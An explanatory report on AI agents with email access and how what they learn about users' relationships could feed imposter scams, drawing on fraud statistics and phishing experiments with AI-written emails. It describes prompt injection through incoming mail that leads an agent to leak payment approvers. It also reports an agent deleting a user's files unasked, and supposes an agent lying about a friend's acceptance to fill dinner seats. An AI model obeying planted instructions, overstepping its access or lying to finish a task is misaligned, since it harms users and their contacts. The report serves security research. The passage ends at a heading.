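# AI agents with inbox access and deception that exploits users' relationships

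## What inbox agents can see and how that knowledge could be misused

An inbox agent is an AI system that can read a person's email or calendar and may also send messages, file them or schedule meetings for them. Most combine a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, with tools for searching and writing email. They became ordinary consumer products during 2026. People use them to find old bookings, answer routine messages or spot conflicting appointments.

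An agent must be able to read a mailbox to do this work, and a mailbox is also a record of its owner's relationships. It shows whose requests the owner answers within minutes, who approves the owner's expenses, who lent the owner money and who has stopped writing. An assistant can use this information to help the owner, but a swindler could use it to choose whom to impersonate in an imposter scam, a fraud in which the deceiver poses as a person or organization the target trusts or obeys.

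### How an agent gets access

Most users meet the question of access as a consent screen. They choose an app, sign in to their mail provider and approve a permission scope, the defined set of things an account holder lets an application do. Google's *GmailScopes*, a reference page for programmers, lists scopes that let an app do the following in Gmail:

- view metadata (the facts around a message, such as who wrote to whom and when) without the body
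- view messages and settings
- send email on the user's behalf
- read, compose and send email
- read, compose, send and permanently delete email

Google advises developers to pick the narrowest scope that will do the job, but companies differ in how far they follow that advice. ChatGPT requests the scope for reading, composing and sending Gmail, plus write access to calendar events and read-only access to contacts, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). Users have little ability to limit these permissions. If they leave one out and get an error, OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells them to try again and select all of them. By contrast, xAI makes the basic Gmail connection for its assistant, Grok, read-only, and an organization's administrators switch on writing and sending later.

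An assistant's approval settings are separate from its scope, which is the access the mail provider has granted. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that run from "Always ask", under which ChatGPT checks with the user before reading or changing anything, to "Allow all actions". Changing the setting does not revoke the access already granted. A user who picks "Always ask" has therefore still authorized an app that can technically send mail, and is relying on the assistant's own software to stop it from doing so without approval.

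An agent connected to a mailbox rarely reads all of it. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Google's Gemini 3 model can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at a time, but one person's mail and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, it looks for the trip in recent emails, searches for past restaurant reservations and combines the results. The same steps would let an agent assemble a list of people the user trusts on request, though Google lists misread family roles and missed divorces among the system's known faults.

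Agents can also retain what they learn. If the user has turned on ChatGPT's Memory feature, information from connected Google apps may shape later conversations. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* warns that disconnecting the app does not delete existing chats or saved memories, so the assistant may still hold information from the inbox months after the user withdraws access. Meta's *Introducing Muse* gives a more benign example, in which an agent remembers the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations, but those friends never saw a consent screen. When OpenAI launched an earlier ChatGPT agent, Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asked what happens to the data of the user's family and employer. The same question applies to any mailbox, since other people wrote much of what is in it.

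Some agents now act without a new request from the user each time. ChatGPT users on eligible plans can set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, optionally with conditions on the sender or subject. This is convenient, but it also lets someone outside the account trigger the agent by sending the user an email.

### The products at the end of 2026

Google's version is Personal Intelligence, which lets the Gemini assistant and Google Search draw on Gmail, Photos and other Google apps. It began in January 2026 as a test feature that users had to switch on. By March, free users in the United States could use it on personal accounts, but not on accounts managed by employers or schools, according to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026). In April it reached paying subscribers in most of the world, with an exception in Europe, according to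 Richards (2026), in *Google Gemini Personal Intelligence is now rolling out globally*. In late November, Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that Search could now draw on Google Wallet, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow within weeks. Google presents Personal Intelligence mainly as a way to get better answers and recommendations.

Meta's Muse does more on the user's behalf. It can send email, fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can access email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Users choose whether Muse can send mail or only read it, and Meta has it check with them before sending a message. Muse launched in the United States with a free tier, which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called sufficient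 for "the vast majority of users", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

OpenAI answered in September with Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. At first, personal subscribers needed a plan costing at least $100 a month. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 plan and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Dots are now on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). They will soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them in on conversations (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). If this becomes common, people who have never used an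 agent will get used to dealing with other people's agents.

ChatGPT users can connect a mailbox without a Dot. Since late August, subscribers on most paid plans have been able to link several Google accounts at once, so a single question can draw on both a person's work and private correspondence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar became available on every plan, including the free one, on October 27. The Microsoft Outlook connection also covers shared and delegated mailboxes, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, so one employee's assistant may be able to search a team's shared mail.

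Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In OpenClaw's best-known mishap, a Meta employee, Summer Yue, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then, as Axios recounts, watched it delete files from her Mac. Although no deceiver was involved, the episode is relevant here because the agent used access Yue had freely given to do something she plainly did not want.

It is harder to say how many people have connected a mailbox to any of these, because the companies' announcements specify which plans include an agent, but a subscriber may never link an email account. Reports from individual users suggest that some have handed over a great deal. *Blame My AI Agent* (Siegler, 2026), a technology writer's column from November, describes years of struggling to keep an inbox empty and then letting agents take it over. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software site martinfowler.com,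 had already reported in February that "very senior and powerful people" were setting up agents on their mail, some of which replied to messages without showing them to anyone first. A person who no longer reads their inbox is less likely to notice a strange reply in it.

### Who gets deceived

In relationship-targeted deception, the deceiver uses knowledge of the target's relationships to choose the supposed sender, story or timing. An example is a false invoice that appears to come from the one supplier a bookkeeper never questions, sent in the week when the bookkeeper's manager is away. The term does not cover a false invoice sent to ten thousand strangers.

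Someone could misuse what an inbox agent knows to harm the user, with a message posing as a contact such as a sister, boss or bank, or to harm a contact, with a message posing as the user. The two need different protection. To fool the user, a deceiver mainly needs information, and can send the false message from an address unconnected to the agent. Stopping the agent from emailing the user's contacts therefore does little to protect the user if what the agent has found can leak some other way. For the contact, sending access is the greater worry, because a message from the user's real address, perhaps inside an existing conversation, gives the contact little reason for suspicion. The contact also has no settings to change, and may not know that the agent exists.

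### Four routes to misuse

An outsider can try to steer the agent by placing text in content it will read, such as an email, so that the agent mistakes the text for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the developer's rules, the user's request and the body of an incoming email all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which parts to follow. Developers train models to ignore instructions that appear in mail or web pages, which makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. If the agent reads all incoming mail, an outsider can get text to it by sending an email, without a password or a click from the user.

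Suppose a choir's treasurer has an agent that sorts their email. A stranger's message causes the agent to look up who approves the choir's payments and reply with that person's name. A few days later, the treasurer gets a request for money that seems to come from that person.

*Agentic Email* explains why giving an agent full access to a mailbox is so risky. The agent reads untrusted content, holds sensitive information and can communicate with the outside, a combination the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Many websites also send password resets by email, so an attacker may be able to get into the user's other accounts. Its author had heard of no major breach through an email agent as of February 2026, but suspected this was due more to a lack of attackers than to a lack of openings.

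An intruder who is already inside the account doesn't need to trick the model. Someone who gets hold of a retired teacher's password, for example, could ask the assistant which relatives the teacher has helped with money, get an answer in seconds, and write to a nephew from the teacher's own address. The assistant saves the intruder time, since a few questions can replace days of reading through years of correspondence. The assistant's account is also another way in, since anyone who gets into it may be able to reach every mailbox the user has connected without knowing any of the email passwords.

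People who hold this knowledge legitimately can also use it against others. The simplest case is the account's owner. A consultant who has fallen out with a business partner might have an agent search ten years of mail for the clients most attached to that partner, then send each of them a false story about the partner's health. Checking the sender's identity would not catch this, because the sender is genuine and only the pretext (the invented story that makes a deceptive message look reasonable) is false.

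The case of providers is less clear. Nothing in their published policies amounts to a plan to deceive anyone, and the closest practice on record is advertising. In October, Sood (2026) reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that Google still does not use Gmail content to personalize ads by default, but may do so once a user connects Gmail to a Google service that carries personalized advertising. Google adds that it does not give advertisers a user's name or email address without permission. Meta says that Muse keeps conversations and stored data away from its ad systems. OpenAI says that it does not target ads with data from connected Google apps, but its exceptions include anything the user pastes into a chat or that appears in ChatGPT's answers. Targeted ads are not lies, and most users would probably consider them much less serious than fraud. But the companies set these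 limits in their own policies, which they can change after a user has connected a mailbox.

In the remaining route to misuse, nobody intends harm. A user might ask an agent to fill the last seats at a charity dinner, and the agent, though never asked to lie, might tell a hesitant guest that an old friend has accepted when the friend has not replied. Agents that negotiate, or that look for ways to help unprompted, will often be in situations where a small lie about a mutual friend would accomplish the task. Defences against outsiders don't prevent this, because the pressure to lie comes from the task. Only behavioural tests can show how often current models lie under this pressure.

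### Why the evidence comes in pieces

No study has traced the full process from an agent having access to a mailbox to a person losing money or a password because of it. This is partly because researchers cannot ethically defraud people, so experiments on the public tend to measure a harmless substitute, such as the share of recipients who click the link in a test message. Victims who report a fraud can describe the message that fooled them but seldom know how the sender learned so much about them. The companies that run the agents hold the records of what each agent retrieved and for whom. The always-on agents reached ordinary subscribers only in the autumn of 2026, too late for any full year of fraud statistics to reflect them.

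The remaining evidence covers single links in the chain. Complaint records help show how much harm imposters already do without agents, and experiments test whether a familiar name or a true detail makes people more likely to comply. Studies of hijacked mailboxes (real accounts that an intruder controls) show what criminals do with this kind of access. Other researchers have measured how much a mailbox reveals about its owner's relationships, or tested what agents do with such material and how well safeguards work. Multiplying the resulting rates together would not give anyone's actual risk, because a click rate from an office experiment and a leak rate from a simulated mailbox describe different people and different messages, and often different generations of AI model.

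## Complaint records and case reports of imposter scams

Imposters were taking billions of dollars a year from the public before inbox agents became common. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which keeps the main US count, found that people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). Nearly one in three of the fraud reports it received concerned an imposter.

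More than half of the money went to scammers posing as institutions. Business imposters took nearly $1 billion, and fake banks were the most expensive kind. Government imposters took about $920 million. The FTC received more than a million imposter reports. Those about government imposters rose 40% in a year, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. The sender poses as a real toll program and threatens late fees or a suspended vehicle registration if the driver doesn't pay right away. A scammer can send that text to every phone number in a region without knowing anything about the recipients.

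### The fake security alert

Some of the costliest scams start with a false alarm about the target's money. In one version, someone who claims to work for the target's bank calls about suspicious activity on the account. The FTC described two other versions in August 2025. In one, a supposed government officer says that criminals are using the target's Social Security number. In the other, a fake Microsoft or Apple warning appears on the target's screen with a number to call. The scammer then offers help, which the FTC warns always involves moving money. The scammer may say that the transfer will protect the money, clear the target's name or help catch the "real" criminals, but the money goes to the scammer.

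The alarm is an urgency cue, meaning a deadline, threat or emergency that pushes the target to act before checking. It can work even on careful people, because their worry about fraud gives them a reason to obey. The scammer can also ask for far more than usual, since a person who thinks their account is under attack may empty it. Americans aged 60 and over who lost more than $100,000 to such scams reported combined losses of $445 million in 2024, up from $55 million in 2020.

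In Britain, callers tell the target to move money to a "safe account", according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which compiles data from banks. In Singapore, the scam usually takes two people. The first poses as a bank or insurance representative and asks about a suspicious transaction. When the target denies making it, the caller transfers them to a supposed government official, who accuses them of money laundering and tells them to send money to a "safety account" or hand over cash. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that about 92% of the country's official-impersonation cases took this form.

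These scammers do not need to know who the target's loved ones or bosses are, because most people take a call from their bank seriously, but true details about the target still help. UK Finance says that criminals who pose as police or bank staff often research their victims first, using information from data breaches and earlier scams. A mailbox could supply similar information, such as the name of the target's bank and the date of a recent purchase.

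### Relatives and friends

Figures for scams in which someone poses as a relative or friend are much harder to find. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, combines them with romance fraud. Victims reported losing $929 million in this category, which includes calls from scammers pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. The only separate figure is in the report's chapter on AI, for "distress" scams, in which scammers may clone a loved one's voice. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to those.

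The FTC announced separate 2025 loss totals for scammers who impersonated businesses and government agencies, the two groups its 2024 impersonation rule covers, but none for those who impersonated relatives and friends. Its other figures suggest that losses to fake relatives and friends are small. Subtracting the business and government totals from the $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams leaves about $1.6 billion. The FTC's summary of imposter scams also lists romance scam losses of "$1.48 million", which must be a misprint for billion, given how much the FBI alone recorded. If the $3.5 billion includes all the romance scam losses, little of the remainder can have come from fake relatives and friends. Romance scammers also exploit a relationship, but they build it themselves with a stranger, so they don't need to know whom that person already trusts.

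UK Finance divides scams in which the victim makes the payment into eight types. None is specifically for scammers who pose as relatives or friends, so the British figures can't answer the question either.

Singapore police recorded 1,551 "fake friend call" scams in 2025, with losses of S$4.7 million, and 3,363 scams by people posing as officials, with losses of S$242.9 million. In 2024, fake friend calls were more common, with 4,179 cases compared with 1,504 for official impersonation, but their losses were still less than a tenth as large. Fake friend call cases fell significantly again in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

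One likely reason for the gap is that a scammer posing as a bank or police officer can plausibly ask for more money than one posing as a friend. A friend, even one supposedly stranded abroad, might need a loan, while a bank or police officer can claim that all of a person's savings are in danger.

### Bosses and suppliers

Scammers make much more money by exploiting relationships at work. In business email compromise, the scammer poses as someone the target deals with professionally, often an executive or a supplier, and gets a payment sent to the wrong account. Some scammers forge the sender's address, while others break into a real mailbox. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud cost more. Scams involving fake officials and fake technical support together cost about $2.9 billion, across more than three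 times as many complaints.

The British figures are much smaller. Scammers who posed as suppliers, builders or solicitors with new bank details took £41.3 million. Fake chief executives took £5.6 million in 197 cases. This was the rarest of UK Finance's eight scam types but had the highest average loss. Losses to fake chief executives were the lowest since 2020, and losses to the other British imposters in the table below were the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the falls partly to public warnings and investment in prevention.

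The table compares the 2025 figures, with average losses calculated from the totals.

| Source | Supposed sender | Cases or complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Government official | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| FBI | Technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| FBI | Colleague or business contact | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| UK Finance | Police or bank staff | 6,016 | £55.5 million | £9,200 |
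| UK Finance | Other organization | 18,435 | £36.9 million | £2,000 |
| UK Finance | Supplier, builder or solicitor | 2,305 | £41.3 million | £17,900 |
| UK Finance | Chief executive or other senior manager | 197 | £5.6 million | £28,000 |
| Singapore Police Force | Government official, often after a fake bank call | 3,363 | S$242.9 million | S$72,200 |
| Singapore Police Force | Friend | 1,551 | S$4.7 million | S$3,100 |
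| Singapore Police Force | Colleague or business contact | 377 | S$35.3 million | S$93,600 |

In records of fraud against consumers, scammers mostly impersonate institutions. Knowing about someone's relationships is only one of several ways to gain their trust, and the name of a bank is often enough. This knowledge seems most useful in scams on businesses, where it helps to know who pays the bills, who approves them and which supplier is due a payment, all of which can be found in a work mailbox.

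In 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints of all types that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, fewer than one in a hundred complaints of that type, with losses of $30 million. The number of cases that involved AI is probably higher, because victims can mention it only if they noticed or suspected it. None of the FBI's categories identifies cases in which a scammer learned something from an inbox agent.

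### Three approaches from 2026

In September 2026, Microsoft described a campaign of more than a million emails, sent over three days in August, that appeared to come from chief executives and other senior managers. The scammers wrote to staff who pay company bills and asked for a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. The emails showed the executive's approval, followed by an invoice to the recipient's employer that seemed to come from ServiceNow, a business software company. An invented email exchange followed, in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The scammers put pressure on employees by making it seem that their boss had already approved the bill and they only had to pay it.

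In an email invoice scam that Microsoft examined, the invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same across companies, while the names changed. The scammers could have found those names in public sources, so they may not have needed to read anyone's mail. Someone with access to a real mailbox could have used a genuine conversation instead of inventing one. Microsoft found signs of generative AI in the emails' code, such as long explanatory comments, but could not establish how much of the campaign AI had written. It did not report how many companies paid.

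Other scammers begin with praise. In October, the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack, who had written a book on statistics, received an email from a Gmail account in the name of David Epstein, a best-selling nonfiction author. The email mentioned specific features of the book. In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, Poldrack (2026) describes answering in earnest in case the message was real. Each reply offered flattery, repeated Poldrack's points with parallels from a writer's life and ended with another question. By the second day, the replies sounded so much like AI that Poldrack contacted Epstein's office, which confirmed that Epstein had not sent the emails and that many other authors had received similar ones.

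Poldrack also showed the exchange to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude replied that the first email read like the book's back cover and that the messages contained nothing that only Epstein could have written. After two days, the sender still hadn't asked for anything, and Poldrack was trying to work out what the scam was.

The third case is spear phishing, in which the deceiver tailors a message to one person. Faye Lipson, who investigates scams for the British consumer organization Which?, recounts the case in *Spear-phishing*. A supposed human resources manager at an overseas university invited Lipson to give a paid guest lecture. The sender described Lipson's work accurately, praised it and offered to fit in with Lipson's schedule. Lipson thinks the scammers almost certainly used AI to build a profile from public information, which might once have taken hours.

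The scammers who wrote to Poldrack and Lipson both offered something pleasant and used details that anyone could find online. Neither seems to have relied on urgency. Epstein was a writer Poldrack had heard of, not a friend, and Lipson had no apparent connection with the supposed manager. A scammer who had read their mail could have impersonated someone they knew personally, but we can't tell from these cases how much more convincing that would have been.

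### Gaps in the records

Reported losses are a fraction of actual ones, an FTC official said in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Nobody knows how large the gap is. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, but the FTC's estimate of their true losses ran as high as $81.5 billion, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. The gap may differ between types of scam. Someone who lost a few hundred dollars to a scammer posing as a cousin may be less likely to report it than someone who lost their savings to a scammer posing as a bank, which would make scams by fake relatives look rarer in complaint records than they are.

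The agencies also count different things. According to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, roughly four in five people who reported an imposter to the FTC in 2025 had lost no money. UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding its losses to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

The complaint categories are too broad to isolate the cases most relevant to inbox agents. The FBI's total for business email compromise includes both forged addresses and hijacked mailboxes, although a scammer inside a mailbox can learn far more about the target's relationships. The British figures also don't show how often scammers used information from email. Victims traced only 1% of cases and 7% of losses to an approach by email in 2025, but a scammer who has read someone's mail can also phone them, and UK Finance cautions that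 victims don't always know where the initial compromise happened.

None of these agencies knows how many people scammers approached. The low losses to fake friends in Singapore could mean that people rarely believe them, or that few scammers pose as friends because posing as an official pays much better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many people received each kind of approach and how many complied.

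## Field experiments on the choice of sender and the use of personal details

Experimenters send the messages themselves, so they know how many people received each one, unlike the agencies that collect complaints. They record how many recipients click the link or type in a password. If they change only one thing about the message, such as the sender, they can also estimate how much that change affects these numbers.

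### A message from a friend

The strongest evidence on the choice of sender comes from an experiment that Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues ran at Indiana University in April 2005 and described that year in *Social Phishing*. They emailed students a link to a website outside the university that asked for their university username and password. The email appeared to come from a friend for 487 students, and from an invented person with a university address for another 94. Of the students who got it from an apparent friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who got it from the stranger.

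The researchers found out who was friends with whom without using anyone's mailbox. They wrote a program that collected public profiles from social networking sites, and soon had tens of thousands of relationships. They then matched the names to the university's address book.

Since both groups got the same text, the sender is the best explanation for the gap. The exact percentages are less likely to hold elsewhere, because the students were aged 18 to 24 and the researchers picked them partly for having revealed a lot about themselves online. The stranger's university address may also have reassured people, in which case an outside address would have fooled fewer than 16%.

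A programming mistake accidentally tested how closely people read. The researchers had meant to send some students a message that a friend had forwarded from a group. Instead, the students got a message that was addressed to someone else and appeared to be written by the students themselves. Of the 260 people who received this message, 139 (53%) still fell for it.

Many participants later assumed that the researchers had broken into their email accounts, and others thought the researchers had read their address books. These participants underestimated how much a stranger could learn about their friendships from public pages.

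### What has changed since 2005

Jagatic and colleagues could put a friend's real address on their messages because mail systems did little to check it. They suggested that digital signatures would have protected many of the students. Mail providers now use similar protections. A standard called SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail. Another, DKIM, lets the owner have those servers sign each message, and a third, DMARC, lets the owner ask other providers to reject or set aside messages that falsely claim to come from the domain. If a university has set this up properly, messages from an outsider who forges a student's address will often fail to reach the inbox.

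But these standards check only the domain a message comes from, so they can't confirm who wrote it. The scammer who wrote to Russ Poldrack as David Epstein used a Gmail account, and Gmail's servers are authorized to send mail from Gmail addresses. Someone can also register a domain that looks like the real one. If an intruder writes from a friend's account, or gets an inbox agent to do so, the message passes every check because it did come from that account. Sender authentication has therefore made the kind of forgery used in 2005 harder, but it does little to prevent the misuse of an agent that can send mail.

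People may also be more likely to click a stranger's link in a familiar setting. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, sent more than 1,200 university students a link to supposed party photos from a person who did not exist. About 20% of those who got it by email clicked, compared with 42.5% of those who got it as a Facebook message. Some later said they thought they might know the sender. Results from email may therefore understate how effective the same message could be in a chat app, where people mostly expect to hear from friends.

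### A message from the boss

The Indiana experiment used friends as the supposed senders, but much of the money in the complaint records went to scammers who posed as colleagues and suppliers. Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing*, tested a workplace version at a large public university with about 9,000 employees. They studied lateral phishing, in which an intruder sends phishing messages from a hijacked account, often to the owner's colleagues or contacts. The university's security team had noticed that intruders who got into a supervisor's account tended to write to that supervisor's staff.

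The researchers imitated this without hijacking anything, using the university's reporting lines to make messages appear to come from each recipient's supervisor. In November 2023, they tested three emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Two asked for holiday party ideas and seemed to come from the supervisor. The third announced new dining options and came from a university account that recipients would not recognize.

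| Supposed sender | Greeting | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | First name | 3,022 | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| Supervisor | "Hi Team" | 3,048 | 25.6% | 10.2% |
| Unfamiliar university account | Same text for everyone | 2,925 | 4.0% | 0.2% |

Six people entered data after getting the dining email, compared with 607 after getting one of the supervisor emails. The difference can't be attributed to the supervisor's name alone, because the emails also differed in content. Employees have a reason to answer a request about a party, and they may expect to log in before editing a shared spreadsheet, but few people expect to need a password to read a menu.

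The two supervisor emails make a fairer comparison. Fewer people clicked when the email used the recipient's first name, and about the same share entered data either way. Perhaps a party invitation seems more natural when it's addressed to the whole team. A Utrecht University thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, reports a somewhat similar result from a test at a professional services firm, where emails tailored to the organization led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

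The university's results also show that clicks can be a poor predictor of lost passwords. In October 2023, a supervisor email written by people, which asked for photos for a presentation, got clicks from 37.5% of recipients and data from 7.7%. The GPT-4 supervisor emails sent a month later got fewer clicks (22.8%) but more data (10.0%). Because the emails also differed in topic, the results don't show whether GPT-4 wrote better than people. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that also supports measuring leaked passwords and not just clicks.

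Of the employees who entered data in October, 646 received training and were tested again in November. Ninety-seven of them (15%) entered data again. More than one in five of those who got a supervisor email did so, while nobody who got the dining email clicked. This suggests that the employees had not learned to distrust a request from their boss. Their high rate doesn't prove that the training was useless, because they had all fallen for an earlier message.

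### Details gathered from the web

Personalization is the use of true details about the target, such as their job, projects or acquaintances. A scammer can personalize a message without pretending to be anyone the target knows. In the largest test of personalization, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent messages to about 7,700 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany.

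Czybik and colleagues' software started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, and language models condensed up to five of the resulting pages into a profile. A model then chose a suitable sender from a short list of invented people, all strangers to the recipient, and wrote an email to match, often a conference invitation or a request to collaborate. The software did not collect data from sites such as Facebook or LinkedIn, so it had no list of the recipient's friends like the one in the Indiana experiment. The researchers say collecting that data would have cost more and carried a greater risk of detection.

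The researchers found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. They sent AI-personalized emails to 3,310 of these people and emails personalized by hand to another 100. Everyone else got a generic message, either a standard password-reset notice or an invitation to a staff survey written by GPT-4o. All the employees had been through the university's phishing training, and the researchers had to tell them that a test was coming, which probably made the emails less effective.

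The click rate was 3.9% for generic mail, 10.0% for AI-personalized mail and 24.2% for mail personalized by hand. The researchers did not measure how many people would have gone on to enter a password.

A senior security researcher wrote the hand-personalized emails, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. The researcher had the same information as the software and used the same invented senders, so the better result came from choosing and presenting the details well rather than from knowing more. The 99 delivered emails drew 24 clicks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's rate.

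The AI was much cheaper, at about $0.03 per message, or around $0.30 per click. The human writer spent about half an hour per click. A scammer with thousands of addresses would probably accept the AI's lower success rate, but one who wanted to fool a particular finance director might not.

### How much personalization helped

In both their January preprint and their final August paper, Czybik and colleagues say that personalization multiplied clicks by 2.74. Their institute, BIFOLD, gives the figure as 2.4 in its press release, *AI Goes Phishing*.

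The preprint's detailed results show that the higher number comes from comparing all the personalized emails, including those written by hand, with all the generic ones. For AI-personalized emails alone, the headline rates of 10.0% and 3.9% give a factor of about 2.6. BIFOLD doesn't explain its 2.4. It may have used only the human-written generic email as its baseline, which got clicks from 4.1% of recipients. Or it may have confused two comparisons, since hand-personalized emails also got 2.4 times as many clicks as AI-personalized ones.

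All of these figures probably overstate what the personal details added. Everyone who got a personalized email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic email had none, and people with public information clicked more on generic mail too. As a check, the researchers sent generic emails to some people with public information, and 32 of the 547 who received one clicked (5.9%). Of the 3,177 AI-personalized emails delivered, 330 got a click (10.4%). (The published 10.0% divides by emails sent.) Among people with public information, then, the click rate was about 1.8 times as high for personalized mail as for generic mail, though with only 32 clicks in the generic group, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5.

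Even this smaller gain may not come entirely from personal details, because the personalized emails also had different topics and senders. For example, some people may find a conference invitation more appealing than a password reset.

### When more information did not help

A mailbox contains far more about its owner than a few web pages do, so it matters whether extra information makes a message more convincing. Czybik and colleagues found no such effect at Braunschweig when they divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profiles the software had written. The table's click rates for generic mail combine their results for the two generic messages.

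| Public information | Clicked generic mail | Clicked AI-personalized mail |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Moderate | 6.6% | 12.1% |
| A lot | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Personalization roughly doubled clicks among people with little or moderate information, but barely changed them among people with a lot. The click rates for generic mail are rough because they are based on 10 to 12 clicks per group. The drop from about 12% to 6% for personalized mail is based on much larger numbers.

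Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. They think the models repeated the facts when there were only a few, but with more facts they paraphrased more and moved away from the concrete details that make a message seem personal. Some of the evidence for this is weak, since the typical email kept 17% of the words in the longest profiles and 18% of the words in the others. Alternatively, people with long profiles may tend to be established academics who have learned to ignore the many unsolicited invitations they get. That would explain why they resisted invitations to an invented conference but clicked on generic messages about as often as everyone else.

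If the models' limitations explain the software's lower click rate, the gap may already be smaller. The software used small open models that could run on the researchers' own computers, mostly from 2024, with one from January 2025. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Models at the end of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and the human writer got a much higher click rate using the same web pages. But if the rate was low because prominent people distrust invitations from strangers, better writing would not raise it much, though a better choice of sender might.

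### A smaller test with higher rates

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, got much higher click rates, from 101 people recruited mainly around universities. Participants could receive a $5 gift card or have the money donated. They knew they would get "targeted marketing emails" but not that these would imitate phishing. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

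- 12% clicked on an adapted spam email.
- 54% clicked on an email by human experts.
- 54% clicked on emails researched and written by AI.
- 56% clicked on AI emails that people had checked and could edit.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the AI emails, and GPT-4o researched the participants. The software's profiles were accurate and sufficiently detailed in 88% of cases. In another 8%, it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described someone else. Participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made the task easier. Someone with access to an inbox would identify its owner even more easily.

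The personalized AI emails had more than four times the click rate of the comparison email, but that email was ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until mail filters let it through. The experts' email is a more useful comparison. It used far less personal detail than the AI emails and did just as well. It offered a place on a research project broad enough to suit many fields, supposedly from a respected researcher at a top university. A plausible opportunity from an impressive stranger may have been enough for these participants, many of whom were looking for jobs or research positions.

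A formatting error makes the experts' result harder to interpret. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link appeared in an unintended form, and 72% of those recipients clicked. That leaves about five clicks among the other 13 people, or 38%. The groups are too small to show whether the AI emails were better, worse or equally good.

The participants' explanations give some support to the idea that personalization increases trust. About 40% of those who answered in the AI groups said personalization made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the spam group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had used an unfamiliar domain.

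The gap between AI and experts closed mainly because the human result fell, so their tie at 54% doesn't prove that AI had caught up. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment led by Heiding, GPT-4 emails got clicks from up to 44% of recipients and those written with a human method got up to 79%, according to Czybik and colleagues. Heiding and colleagues judged 71% of their 2024 AI emails good enough to send without changes, up from 25% the year before, which is a better sign of progress.

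*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, also found that AI-personalized emails got more clicks than a generic one. The personalized emails went to people who had filled in a form sent to students on cybersecurity and machine learning courses, while the generic email went to engineering students on a list supplied by the university's IT department. Some of the difference in clicks may therefore reflect who was in each group.

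### Could AI catch the messages?

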